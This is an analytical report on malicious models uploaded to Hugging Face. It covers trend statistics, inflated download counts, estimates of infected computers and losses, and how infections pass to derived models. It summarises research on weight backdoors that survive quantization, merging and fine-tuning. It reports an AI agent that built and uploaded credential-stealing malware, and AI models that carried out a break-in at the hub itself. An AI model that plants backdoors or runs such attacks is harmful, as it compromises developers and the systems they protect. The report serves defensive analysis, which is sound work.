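Zhao and colleagues sorted their 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts by month of publication, from March 2022 to June 2024. The monthly counts fluctuate but generally rise, and are highest in the first two quarters of 2024. The researchers took this as a sign that attacks were becoming more frequent or more sophisticated.

The hub's growth could produce the same pattern. JFrog's *Software Supply Chain State of the Union 2025* counts 79,470 new Hugging Face packages in 2022, 345,279 in 2023 and 1,003,606 in 2024. If the same tiny share of uploads had been malicious throughout, and uploads had been spread evenly within each year, a little over half of the 100 finds would date from the first half of 2024 and only about seven from 2022.

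Removals also lower the counts for the early months, because a model uploaded in 2022 could appear in the series only if it was still online when the mirror copied it. Ten of the finds came from one account, and if its owner uploaded them within a few weeks, those ten models could account for much of a peak.

### A fivefold increase with no counts behind it

Kellas and colleagues cite the Ant Group study for a fivefold yearly increase in the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face, but the study's text contains no such figure. The number probably comes from a press release in which JFrog (2025) said that Hugging Face had gained more than a million models in 2024, "with an accompanying 5x increase in malicious models".

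JFrog's 2025 report, which the press release announced, puts the increase at 6.5-fold instead. Neither document gives the number of malicious models JFrog found in 2023 or 2024, so outsiders can't check either ratio. JFrog's 2026 report, which counts 495 malicious models in 2025, makes the ratios harder to interpret because it describes 2025 as the first year in which Hugging Face was among the sites JFrog tracked for malicious packages.

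The press release also describes a rise in the number of malicious models, not in their share of uploads. By JFrog's figures, new uploads grew 2.9-fold in 2024, so the malicious share grew about 2.2-fold if malicious uploads grew 6.5-fold, or about 1.7-fold if they grew fivefold. The 2026 report puts the hub's growth in 2024 at roughly fourfold, which would reduce these increases to about 1.6-fold and 1.25-fold.

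The 495 models of 2025 don't show whether the number is rising, because there is no earlier count to compare them with. JFrog had found around 100 malicious models by February 2024. If the 6.5-fold increase started from that figure, there would have been about 650 in 2024, and 495 would be a drop of about a quarter. That starting point is a guess, but the published numbers are compatible with a decline.

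Yearly totals on other sites also vary widely. JFrog reports that malicious packages on npm rose from 31,132 in 2024 to 171,592 in 2025, while those on NuGet, a site for Microsoft's .NET software, fell from 671 to 19. So even a reliable comparison of two years on Hugging Face would not establish a trend.

### Four reasons for a rising count

The number of malicious models that researchers find depends on three things:

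malicious models found = models uploaded × malicious share × share that scanners catch

If uploads grew 2.9-fold and scanners caught 80% of malicious models instead of 40%, the number of malicious models detected would grow 5.8-fold with no change in their share of uploads. That increase is between JFrog's two published figures.

Scanning has certainly increased. In JFrog's announcement of its work with Hugging Face, JFrog executive Asaf Karas said the company had assigned more experts to scanning the hub because it had found malicious models there in early 2024. Under a partnership announced in March 2025, JFrog would scan every model on the site (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Some of the malicious models found since then would probably have gone unnoticed before.

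The malicious share can rise because of attacks or researchers' tests, and the evidence does not separate the two well. JFrog called 10 of the roughly 100 models it flagged "truly malicious" in early 2024, or about 18 per million repositories. Ali and Case found two real attacks among 105,000 new models in spring 2026, or 19 per million. The rates are similar, but two finds are too few to show whether the share changed, since they are compatible with anything from 2 to 69 per million.

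The share of infected models found in academic searches rose from 1 in 4,200 pickle-based and Keras models in 2024 to 1 in 3,400 in 2025 and 1 in 2,600 new models in spring 2026, but this may not reflect a real increase. The first rise could be chance, because the 23 infected models found in 2025 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 5,300 to 1 in 2,300. The second may come from a difference in method, because Ali and Case scanned new uploads, including some that would soon disappear, whereas the Ant Group mirror also held models that had been online for years.

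The clearest evidence that attacks are increasing is the appearance of a new kind. Hodgkinson found no malicious chat templates in January 2026, but in November two campaigns used them against real users. Attackers have begun to use the method, but two campaigns give little indication of how fast its use is growing.

### Carrying the 2024 rate forward

Hugging Face had 760,999 models in July 2024, according to Zhao and colleagues, and 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026, about 4.3 times as many. The researchers could scan 705,991 of the earlier models. If the share that was malicious had stayed the same, the hub would now have:

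91 ÷ 705,991 × 3,273,389 ≈ 420 malicious models

This number is useful mainly as a threshold. If somebody repeated the 2024 search on the whole hub, finding more than 420 infected models would mean the rate had risen, while finding between 91 and 420 would mean the count had risen but the rate had fallen.

| Malicious models in a repeat search | Compared with the 91 of 2024 | Per million models | Change in rate since 2024 |
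|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | The same | 28 | Down 78% |
| 200 | 2.2 times as many | 61 | Down 53% |
| 420 | 4.6 times as many | 128 | None |
| 800 | 8.8 times as many | 244 | Up 90% |

With 200 finds, a headline could truthfully report that the number of malicious models had more than doubled, even though the chance of picking one at random had halved.

The figure of 420 is not an estimate of how many infected models exist today. Even if nothing had changed since 2024, chance variation and the ten models from one account would give it a range of about 300 to 540. The original 91 include proofs of concept, and some may have been removed from Hugging Face before the search ended. MalHug, the scanner behind the figure, did not examine chat templates or the Python files that come with a model, so Düzgün's five GGUF models would add to the 420.

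The calculation also assumes that people upload the same kinds of files as in 2024, and they do not.

### From pickle to safetensors and GGUF

All 91 malicious models were in pickle-based or Keras formats. Three studies have measured how common pickle is:

| Study | Models covered | What the share is a share of | How the researchers recognised pickle | Pickle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The Ant Group mirror, July 2024 | Format instances | File extension | Just over 55% |
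| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, March 2025 | Repositories | File extension | 44.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, with more than 1,000 downloads a month | Repositories | File extension, then Hugging Face's scan results or their own checks | 9.3% |

The 55% and 9.3% figures for pickle, from two years apart, can't be used to measure a decline across the hub. The 55% covers models of every age and popularity, and counts a repository twice if it offers two formats, while the 9.3% covers only recent, popular repositories.

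The 44.9% figure is a better comparison because it also describes popular repositories, but it includes old ones, which usually keep their original files. Stricter checking explains little of the gap, since only about 6% of the files that Qin and colleagues suspected of needing pickle, based on their extensions, turned out not to need it. Most likely, developers of popular new models have largely stopped using pickle, while most of the old files are still online.

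Pickle models are still widely downloaded. Kellas and colleagues found that popular repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked at least one model in 219 of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories they checked, and anyone who wants to use such a model has to loosen the protection or turn it off.

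The change of format lowers the projection. Suppose the pickle and Keras models of 2024 are all still online, and 9.3% of the roughly 2.5 million repositories added since then contain pickle files. The hub would then have about 610,000 models in those formats. At the 2024 rate of 1 in 4,200, about 150 would be malicious. This one reasonable change in the assumptions cuts the projection by almost two thirds, from 420, but the lower figure is no more reliable, because less popular uploads may use pickle more or less often.

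The move away from pickle also makes older scanners less useful for measuring trends. The formats that MalHug examines made up about 60% of the format instances in the 2024 mirror. A MalHug scan of the hub now would probably find code to examine in a much smaller share of models and report a lower infection rate.

Part of that fall would be real, but part would only reflect attackers moving from pickle to GGUF templates and to the Python files beside a model's weights, which MalHug does not examine. To measure a trend, researchers need to report each method of attack separately and say which ones their scanner covers.

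### An AI agent that published malicious models

The campaign that JFrog discovered on 24 November 2026 shows that an attacker can move between these methods in a day. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent built to carry out attacks, had created, uploaded and tested the malware. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

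The agent's first upload posed as a small Llama model and contained a program for stealing credentials. The upload could run code through custom Python files, two malicious pickle files, and a chat template designed to escape its isolation. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's secrets to Hugging Face.

The account then published nine malformed repositories to test how software loads a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Five hours after the first model, it published another that posed as a Mistral model. This one had no weights or pickle files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code looked for storage folders and database settings that seem to have belonged to one particular system for running models.

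Of the campaign's 13 repositories, two were the fake models, nine were the tokenizer tests, and the other two were for stolen data. One campaign could therefore add 1, 2, 11 or 13 to a yearly total, depending on what the researcher counts.

This is some evidence that malicious uploads may become easier to produce. Writing malware, testing it against real software and changing it when a scanner catches it is harder than uploading it, and here an agent apparently did much of that harder work within hours. But the case does not show how much human help the agent had, or how long a skilled person would have needed. The attack was also poor, since its only known victim was the agent itself.

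If such campaigns became common, the gap between yearly totals and one-day counts would widen. For example, ten agent-run campaigns a month, each with 13 repositories that stayed online for half a day, would add 1,560 repositories to a yearly total, more than three times the 495 models that JFrog reported for 2025. A scan on an average day would find about two of them.

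## How many people does an infected model reach, and what do they lose?

A yearly total of infected models is a poor guide to damage, because many of them infect nobody and one popular model could infect thousands of computers. An estimate of harm has to follow each model past the download:

infected computers = genuine downloads × share of users who start the malware × share of their computers on which it works

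total loss = infected computers × average loss per computer

A genuine download is one made by a person who intends to use the model, not by a bot, a scanner or the attacker. The share of these people who start the malware depends on the route it takes. Whether it then works depends on their operating system, software versions and antivirus program.

If any factor is close to zero, the others hardly matter. Help Net Security reports that the uploader of the two reverse-shell models from early 2025 packed them in an archive format that PyTorch's default loading function can't open. Anyone who tried to load them in the usual way would have got an error, so the models may have had no victims in their eight months online.

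By contrast, the reverse shell that Ali and Case caught in spring 2026 had only 108 downloads, but the user didn't have to do anything except load or run the model. If 60% of the downloads were genuine, 80% of those users loaded the model and a quarter of them had software that let the code run, it would have infected about 13 computers. All three percentages are assumptions, as are most of those below, because nobody has published measurements of them.

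### What a download count records

According to an October 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site's download totals count every request for certain files, by default a small configuration file, rather than people or completed downloads. This includes HEAD requests, which return information about a file without downloading it, so software that only checks whether its saved copy is current can add to the total. For GGUF models, every GGUF file counts, so a person who copies a whole repository with ten compressed versions of a model adds ten, though Hugging Face expects most people to download just one.

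One person can also be counted many times, because download figures are not deduplicated by user, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly, treating everything that one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download (*Datasets Download Stats*). For models, publishers can work out the number of unique downloaders from request logs, but only for their own models and only on an expensive business plan. The publisher of an infected model is the attacker, so outsiders have only the public download count.

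Automated systems account for an unknown part of that number. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, lists automated build systems, bots and repeated fetches as sources of inflation, particularly for small models. Security scanners probably also inflate the count. Düzgün's program requested the beginning and end of each GGUF file, and each request should count as a download under Hugging Face's rule. A few dozen such requests could be a large part of the total for a model with 108 downloads.

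Download counts can also understate how many people a model reaches. *The ATOM Report* points out that a company may download a model once, store it and then use it on a large scale. Düzgün treats the number of downloads as an upper limit on the number of affected users, which is right only if each copy stays with the person who downloaded it.

Hugging Face's all-time download counts can fall even when no one deletes a model. In the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user recorded the count for one Qwen model falling from 19.7 million to 18.0 million between 8 and 13 June 2026. The count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10.4% over the same five days. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue. An error of 10% is small compared with the other uncertainties here.

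### Counts that somebody has inflated on purpose

Attackers also inflate popularity figures to look trustworthy. TechRadar reports that accounts in the fake game-cheat campaign of November 2026 traded about 340,000 stars on GitHub, where a star works like a "like".

The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026 is the best-known case on Hugging Face. Its page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its published evidence concerns the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Heise's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* also attributes most of the likes to automated accounts.

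It is reasonable to infer that the downloads were fake too. Somebody who bought or built 657 accounts to like a page would probably have inflated the download count as well, since that is easier and doesn't need accounts. The small number of likes per download is weaker evidence than it seems. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of what popular models on Hugging Face have in common, found a correlation of only 0.36 between downloads and likes, so plenty of legitimate models have many of one and few of the other.

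Some news reports nevertheless treated the download count as the number of computers that received the malware. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reports that the criminals distributed their malware "to more than 240,000 computers". That would be true only if every request came from a different person who then ran the script on a suitable Windows machine.

### How many computers did the fake Privacy Filter infect?

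No victim count exists, so the estimate has to start with a guess at the number of genuine downloads. If downloads were genuine at the same rate as likes, 10 in 667, about 3,700 downloads would be genuine. The true number could be much higher, because the page reached the top of the trending list, where thousands of real people must have seen it. It could also be lower, because some of those 3,700 downloads would have come from scanners and mirrors.

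The next factor is the share of those people who ran the script. The page had instructions to run it, and anyone who wanted a working model had little reason not to. Others would have saved the model for later, read the code first or never got round to running it.

The malware worked only on Windows, and its script failed silently on Linux and macOS, which many machine-learning developers use. It asked Windows users for administrator rights, and refusing would presumably have stopped the installation. The stealer also checked for signs of a virtual machine and for an unusually small disk, screen or memory, which suggest a researcher's test computer.

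| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine downloads (assumed) | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Share who ran the script (assumed) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Share of their computers on which it worked (assumed) | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Infected computers | 20 | 600 | 21,000 |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but each requires all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the logarithm of each factor's error, add the squares and take the square root. This narrows the range to about 75 to 7,000 computers. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the first row, and Hugging Face could reduce it by examining its own logs.

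Even the highest figure in the table is less than a tenth of the 244,000. The table also leaves out six related repositories that HiddenLayer found under another account. That account uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before the discovery, but their download numbers are not public.

### How many did the five GGUF models infect?

The download counts for the GGUF models of November 2026 look more believable, because they are small and nobody has reported signs of inflation. ThreatRoundup reports that by 27 November, Mir2k's two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads and timdedid's three had 482 in total. Faisal dates the later total of 2,807 to an independent check on 28 November, so some of the extra 379 downloads may have come from people who had read about the malware and wanted to look at it.

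Most of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads probably came before its templates were armed. By the 27th, one of its two models had been online for about five days and the other for about three, but their templates had been armed for only about one day. If people downloaded the models at a steady rate, between a fifth and a third of the 1,946 copies were armed, or about 390 to 650. If the 379 later downloads were split between the two accounts in the same proportion as before, they added about 300 armed copies, for a total of 690 to 950. The other copies will stay dormant, because the disabled repositories can no longer supply the armed template.

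Mir2k's lure was crude and timdedid's model was small for agent work, so the table assumes that only a small share of armed copies led to an infection.

| Assumed values except in the first row (low / middle / high) | Mir2k | timdedid |
|---|---|---|
| Armed downloads (estimated from the counts) | 700 / 800 / 950 | 560 / 560 / 560 |
| Genuine share | 30% / 60% / 90% | 30% / 60% / 90% |
| Share who pasted the command, or had an agent that could run it | 0.5% / 3% / 10% | 1% / 5% / 20% |
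| Share of cases in which it worked | 30% / 50% / 80% | 10% / 30% / 60% |
| Infected computers | 0.3 / 7 / 68 | 0.2 / 5 / 60 |

The middle guesses give about a dozen infected computers across the two campaigns, and the full range is from none to about 130. Even under the most pessimistic assumptions here, fewer than 5% of the downloads led to an infection. These estimates exclude copies of the timdedid model that people downloaded from Ollama.

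The dozen is about the same as the 13 computers that Ali and Case's reverse shell might have reached, although the GGUF models had 26 times as many downloads. Ranking infected models by downloads alone would put them in the wrong order.

### What the malware takes

The program in the fake Privacy Filter ran once and did not survive a restart, but one run was enough to steal a victim's data. HiddenLayer found eight collectors that ran in parallel and covered browsers, Discord accounts, crypto wallets and wallet extensions, screenshots of every monitor, and files such as saved server logins. The program also took session cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. A thief who copies one may be able to enter the account without a password or a second login code. HiddenLayer therefore told victims to stop logging in to anything from the infected computer,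 change every stored password, and move their cryptocurrency to a new wallet created on a clean machine.

Mir2k's trojan, ollie, was designed to stay on the computers it infects. ThreatRoundup describes a scheduled task that runs every ten minutes and helper processes that monitor the main one. The trojan records keystrokes, the screen and the webcam. It steals passwords from Chrome, Edge and Brave and looks for the popular crypto wallets Phantom and MetaMask. When the computer is idle, it mines the cryptocurrency Monero and sends the results through Tor. Its mining method suits ordinary processors, so the attacker would gain little from the expensive graphics cards that many people who run models at home have.

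The AI agent behind JFrog's November 2026 case targeted servers. Its malware read the settings of the container it was running in, where operators often keep passwords and access keys. It also looked for the token that a program uses to identify itself to Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers.

The harm from a reverse shell depends on what the person at the other end does with it. The decoy computer that JFrog set up in 2024 recorded no commands. The uploader may have been a researcher who never meant to use the connection or an attacker who recognised the decoy, or nobody may have been watching.

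The best available figure for the loss per computer comes from password-stealing malware in general. Infosecurity Magazine cites data from the security company KELA showing that about 3.9 million infected machines had yielded at least 347 million login credentials, or roughly 89 each. At that rate, 600 computers infected by the fake Privacy Filter would have lost about 53,000 credentials. Many of those would be old, duplicated or of no use to a thief, so estimating the money lost would require further assumptions.

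### Losses that somebody has documented

As of early December 2026, no court record, company statement or incident report appears to confirm a loss from an infected neural network that somebody downloaded. The closest evidence is a set of complaints about a model from one of the reverse-shell accounts of 2024. JFrog reports that users warned of a dangerous payload in the model and that Hugging Face blocked it after several such reports. JFrog infers that these users were victims, but they could have found the payload without being harmed by it, and JFrog doesn't mention any losses. In JFrog's November 2026 case, the only known victim was the agent that had built the malware.

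Two well-documented cases fall just outside the definition of an infected model. In the first, a Californian named Ryan Mitchell Kramer offered a program that supposedly generated AI art. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Santa Clarita Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Hacking Disney Employee's Computer* (2025), it contained a malicious file that gave him access to the computers of at least three people. One of them worked for Disney and had stored personal and work passwords in an online account. Kramer used these passwords to enter Disney's internal chat system, Slack, and downloaded about 1.1 terabytes of data from thousands of channels. When the employee didn't respond to his threats, he published the data, along with the employee's bank and medical information.

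404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* identifies the program as an extension for ComfyUI, a popular interface for image-generating models. The extension was not a neural network, but Kramer aimed it at people who run models at home. The security company SentinelOne, cited by SecurityWeek, found that NullBulge, the group name Kramer used, had planted malicious code on both GitHub and the model hub Hugging Face.

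The second case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which began with a malicious dataset. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the intruder stole credentials, including some for cloud services, and moved through several internal clusters. Fortune (2026) names OpenAI's models as the attacker and dates the break-in to 9 to 13 July. Most of the models' 17,600 actions failed. The break-in is a confirmed case of a file on a model hub causing a loss, but the victim was the hub itself.

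The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that people have lost little. Someone whose crypto wallet is emptied may never connect the theft with a model they tried a month earlier. Companies that trace a break-in to a stolen password don't always learn how the thief got it, or tell the public if they do. The Disney case became public largely because Kramer published the files. If he had quietly sold the employee's password, there might be no record of how it got out.

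### Why a developer's computer is worth more

Kramer broke into a personal computer, but most of what he stole belonged to its owner's employer. Software developers are especially valuable targets because their machines often hold keys to company servers, cloud accounts and the systems that publish software. The software-security company Sonatype, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*, says that developers' machines and automated build systems often sit "close to sensitive data and production access". It adds that the malicious download is increasingly the first step of a larger break-in.

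People who download models are often developers, and the choice of bait can narrow the group further. OpenAI's real Privacy Filter finds and removes personal information in text, so the people looking for it probably included many who handle other people's personal information at work.

The average loss per computer is very hard to estimate because a few cases can outweigh all the others. As an invented example, suppose that one infected computer in a hundred leads to a company break-in costing $1 million, and that each of the others costs its owner $500. With 600 infected computers, the expected loss is about $6.3 million, and the six company break-ins account for 95% of it.

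For the dozen computers in the GGUF campaigns, the same assumptions give an expected loss of about $126,000. But there is an 89% chance that none of the twelve leads to a company break-in, in which case the total loss is only $6,000. Small campaigns will therefore usually look harmless afterwards, even if their expected loss was considerable, and counting confirmed losses from a handful of them will tend to understate the risk.

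Companies can limit what infected models steal more easily than they can reduce the number of infected models. If employees test unfamiliar models on a machine without passwords or access keys, malware that infects the machine has much less to steal.

### Malicious software packages by comparison

Sonatype found 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025 on the sites where programmers get ready-made components, but many of them would not infect anybody. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 56% were "repository abuse", such as pages that try to get people to click on spam links, and another 28% were potentially unwanted software, including empty packages and demonstrations. The remaining 16%, about 73,000 packages, is nearly 150 times the 495 malicious models that JFrog counted on Hugging Face in the same year. JFrog's count may also include harmless tests, so the real gap could be wider.

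After download, a malicious package also needs fewer steps than an infected model to harm someone. An npm package can contain a script that runs on installation, so nobody has to load a model, paste a command or let an agent act. The Hacker News (2026) describes a package that fetched a remote-control program as soon as a developer installed it. Packages also install other packages automatically, so people can get a malicious one without choosing it.

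The documented damage from malicious packages is also much larger. A 2025 npm campaign leaked 83,000 secrets, while no campaign with infected models has a confirmed damage total.

Some of the same criminals may be behind both problems. On 26 April 2026, the server that delivered the fake Privacy Filter's stealer also delivered a program that contacted a server known from the npm attack just described. HiddenLayer concludes that the campaigns are possibly linked, though criminals also rent servers to one another. If they are linked, a group that already knew how to reach developers through packages also used the model hub to spread malware.

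## How far does the harm spread beyond the first download?

The estimates of harm so far cover only the people who download an infected model. Some of them train the model further, compress it or merge it with others, then publish the result. An infection can also spread through accounts and software that many models depend on, or through an AI agent that acts on a hidden instruction.

### How models descend from one another

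A derived model has to inherit another model's weights, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), and using the same architecture or code is not enough. Developers make derived models in four main ways:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, which changes the weights.
- An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds small trained modules.
- Quantization, a kind of compression, stores each weight with less precision so that the model runs on a smaller computer.
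- Merging combines the weights of several models, usually by some form of averaging.

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, collected the records of 2,556,240 Hugging Face models in February 2026. Only 750,495 of the records (29%) listed a parent model. After removing faulty links, they had a network of 685,139 models, with 61,386 base models, 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tuned models, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. These figures add up to slightly more than the total, so some models must be counted under more than one type.

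Most derived models have no descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models, of which only 29,286 had both a parent and a child. That is fewer than one derived model in 20. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 147 members over five generations. The base model had 18 children, of which 13 were quantized copies with no descendants. All 128 later models descended from two of the five fine-tuned children. An infection in one of those two could have spread further, but one in a quantized copy would have reached only the people who downloaded it. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep.

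Most derived models descend from the models of a few developers. *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on Hugging Face, lists 134,553 models derived from 271 Qwen models, or about 500 each. It also lists 38,823 derived from 17 models by Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, or about 2,300 each. According to Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen has 151,448 derivatives and gains 180 to 210 a day. The third-largest source of derived models in that report, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantized and ready-to-train form. Infecting a popular repackager's files could therefore affect almost as many descendants as infecting a large laboratory's.

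These counts leave out undeclared links between models. According to *modelDNA*, an earlier study found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face had no documented parent. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's figure, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*. Undeclared links and models on other hubs might explain part of the difference.

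Missing links between parent and derived models matter most after somebody discovers an infection, because the hub can't warn the owners of derived models it doesn't know about. Derived models also tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's. Comparing weights could recover some of the missing links. In a test on 15 real models, *modelDNA*'s program found the right parent in all 13 cases where its database contained one, with no false matches.

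### What passes from parent to child

An exact copy of a model keeps any infection in the file or the weights. But a program that compresses, merges or retrains a model loads it into memory and writes a new file, which leaves out anything the program didn't load.

Malicious instructions in a pickle file run during loading, but they are not part of the weights, so a converted copy of the model normally won't contain them. Bytes after the last weight of a GGUF file also disappear in the first conversion. The pickle malware may still infect the computer of the person doing the conversion, which could give the attacker the password of somebody who publishes models.

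A chat template usually survives when someone builds a new model from an existing one, because the new model needs a template too. Software that converts safetensors models to GGUF normally copies the template into the new file's metadata. Fogel and colleagues say that a poisoned template survives redistribution and affects every application that uses the model. They also found that GGUF accounts for about 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face. A poisoned template in a popular base repository could therefore pass into most of its quantized copies. A poisoned template in a GGUF file, as in the November 2026 campaigns, would probably spread only through exact copies, since few people build new models from GGUF files.

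Quantization probably preserves most weight backdoors too. *modelDNA* compared a Mistral model with a GGUF copy stored at about four bits per weight. On a similarity scale where identical weights score 1, the copy scored 0.998 and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. This evidence is indirect, since a backdoor might depend on tiny changes that rounding removes.

Merging dilutes a backdoor. *modelDNA* notes that all the mainstream merging methods are roughly weighted sums:

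merged weights = a₁ × first model + a₂ × second model + …, where the a's add up to 1

Merging four models in equal parts reduces an attacker's change to one of them to a quarter of its strength. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes an attack meant to work despite this, even when the attacker doesn't know which other models the victim will use. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that this attack and an earlier one on image models had high success rates.

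The backdoor in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) is meant to activate only after a merge, so testing each parent model separately might not reveal it. Fine-tuning the merged model cut the backdoor's success rate to below 25%. But when the models were merged with TIES, a popular merging method, the rate stayed above 80% despite clean-up methods. Fine-tuning the infected parent before the merge exposed the backdoor early, which would give a tester a chance to find it.

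All of this evidence on merging comes from laboratories. The same is true of the evidence on further training, which is more extensive.

### Weight backdoors after further training

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger that make the model do what the attacker wants. Simple backdoors can disappear quickly when a model is trained further on clean data. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), such training reduced the success rate of a simple trigger to 0% in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and to below 5% in a Llama model with about 1 billion, but triggers optimized to last remained effective.

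*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a more realistic case, in which a user trains the infected model for an unrelated job. The backdoor made the model reveal its developer's hidden instructions when the input met a length condition. It still worked about 40% of the time after further training to sort news articles. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model trained from a clean base, so its accuracy would not have alerted the user.

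Two studies from October 2026 tested models that act as agents. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), 3,000 steps of training on clean examples weakened the backdoors but did not remove them. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, the backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12% in a model with 30 billion weights, and from 34% to 42% in a model with 7 billion weights and a backdoor designed to persist. The study used 100 clean test prompts, and if it also used 100 with the trigger, chance could explain either rise. The results still show that this kind of training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor.

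*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies an earlier point of infection, the text on which a developer first trains a model. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of this text, then put the models through three more stages of clean training. With one of their two designs for the poisoned text, the backdoor survived all three stages in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and it was stronger in the larger model. The other design produced a much weaker backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one. If this works at the scale of a commercial model, a laboratory could release an infected base model without knowing it.

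Deliberate attempts to remove an unknown backdoor have had mixed results. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors into a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. They then added a second, harmless backdoor, hoping it would overwrite the first. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Of the rest, 15 survived completely, 10 survived in part, and in 19 cases the old trigger set off the new backdoor's response. The paper reports 115 experiments, but these 44 cases fit a total of 100 better, so the classification may leave some out.

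When the researchers then trained the model to ignore the second backdoor, almost all the original backdoors that had survived stopped working too. But if an attacker had installed two to four backdoors at once, the first step erased only 36% of them. Someone doing ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't attempt either step.

The table brings together the evidence on each kind of infection.

| Infection | Compression or conversion | Further training | Merging | Basis |
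|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle instructions | Lost, but may infect the converter's computer | Lost, with the same risk | Lost, with the same risk | How the format works |
| Python code beside the model | Lost in GGUF, which holds no Python files | Often kept, or the new model links back to it | Kept if the infected parent supplies the code | How loading software works |
| Bytes after the last weight | Lost | Lost | Lost | How the format works |
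| Poisoned chat template | Usually kept | Usually kept | Kept if the infected parent supplies the template | How conversion software works |
| Backdoor in the weights | Probably kept | Ranges from almost never to often, depending on the design | Can survive, even above 80% success | Laboratory experiments |

The only spread from the November 2026 campaigns that anyone has reported is the exact copy of the timdedid model on Ollama.

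### One popular model or 500 obscure ones

Suppose an attacker puts a backdoor in the weights of a base model, and developers make 1,000 derived models from it, in roughly the mix that Wei and colleagues found. The survival rates below are assumptions about the share of derived models in which the trigger still works, not the success rate within one model. A fragile backdoor survives further training in 10% of cases and a durable one in 50%, slightly more than in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

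| Type of derived model | Number | Infected, fragile backdoor | Infected, durable backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 410 | 41 (10%) | 205 (50%) |
| Fine-tuned models | 370 | 37 (10%) | 185 (50%) |
| Quantized models | 200 | 190 (95%) | 190 (95%) |
| Merges | 20 | 2 (10%) | 10 (50%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 590 |

Even a fragile backdoor produces 270 infected models, mostly because quantization leaves it almost intact. The example treats all 1,000 models as direct children. If a backdoor had a 50% chance of surviving each round of training, only about 3% of models would still have it after five rounds. The true share would probably be higher, because a backdoor that survives one round is more likely to be a durable one.

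By comparison, 500 obscure infected models with 200 downloads each and no descendants would have 100,000 downloads in all. If the base model has a million downloads and each derived model has 200, the durable backdoor reaches 1,118,000 downloads, about 11 times as many. If the hub deleted the base model but left its descendants online, the 590 infected ones would still have 118,000 downloads, more than the 500 obscure models.

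The assumed popularity is not extreme. According to Hugging Face, the top 200 models, about 0.01% of the total, receive 49.6% of all downloads. On average, a model in that group has about 10,000 times as many downloads as a model outside it.

Popular base models are also much harder to infect. In this example, an attacker would need at least a 9% chance of infecting one to match the expected reach of the 500 obscure models. Downloads are an imperfect measure of harm, since a backdoor does nothing until somebody enters the trigger.

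### Stolen accounts and abandoned names

Attackers could also reach a popular model through a stolen access token or an abandoned account name, the two routes Zhao and colleagues described. Siddiq and colleagues say a verified badge or a high download count may make users more willing to run a replaced model's code. They present this as a threat, not something they observed.

Token thefts could feed on each other, because malware in the replaced model could steal more publishing tokens. A rough measure of this is:

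new hijacked accounts = infected computers per hijacked account × share with a publishing token × share of tokens that the attacker uses

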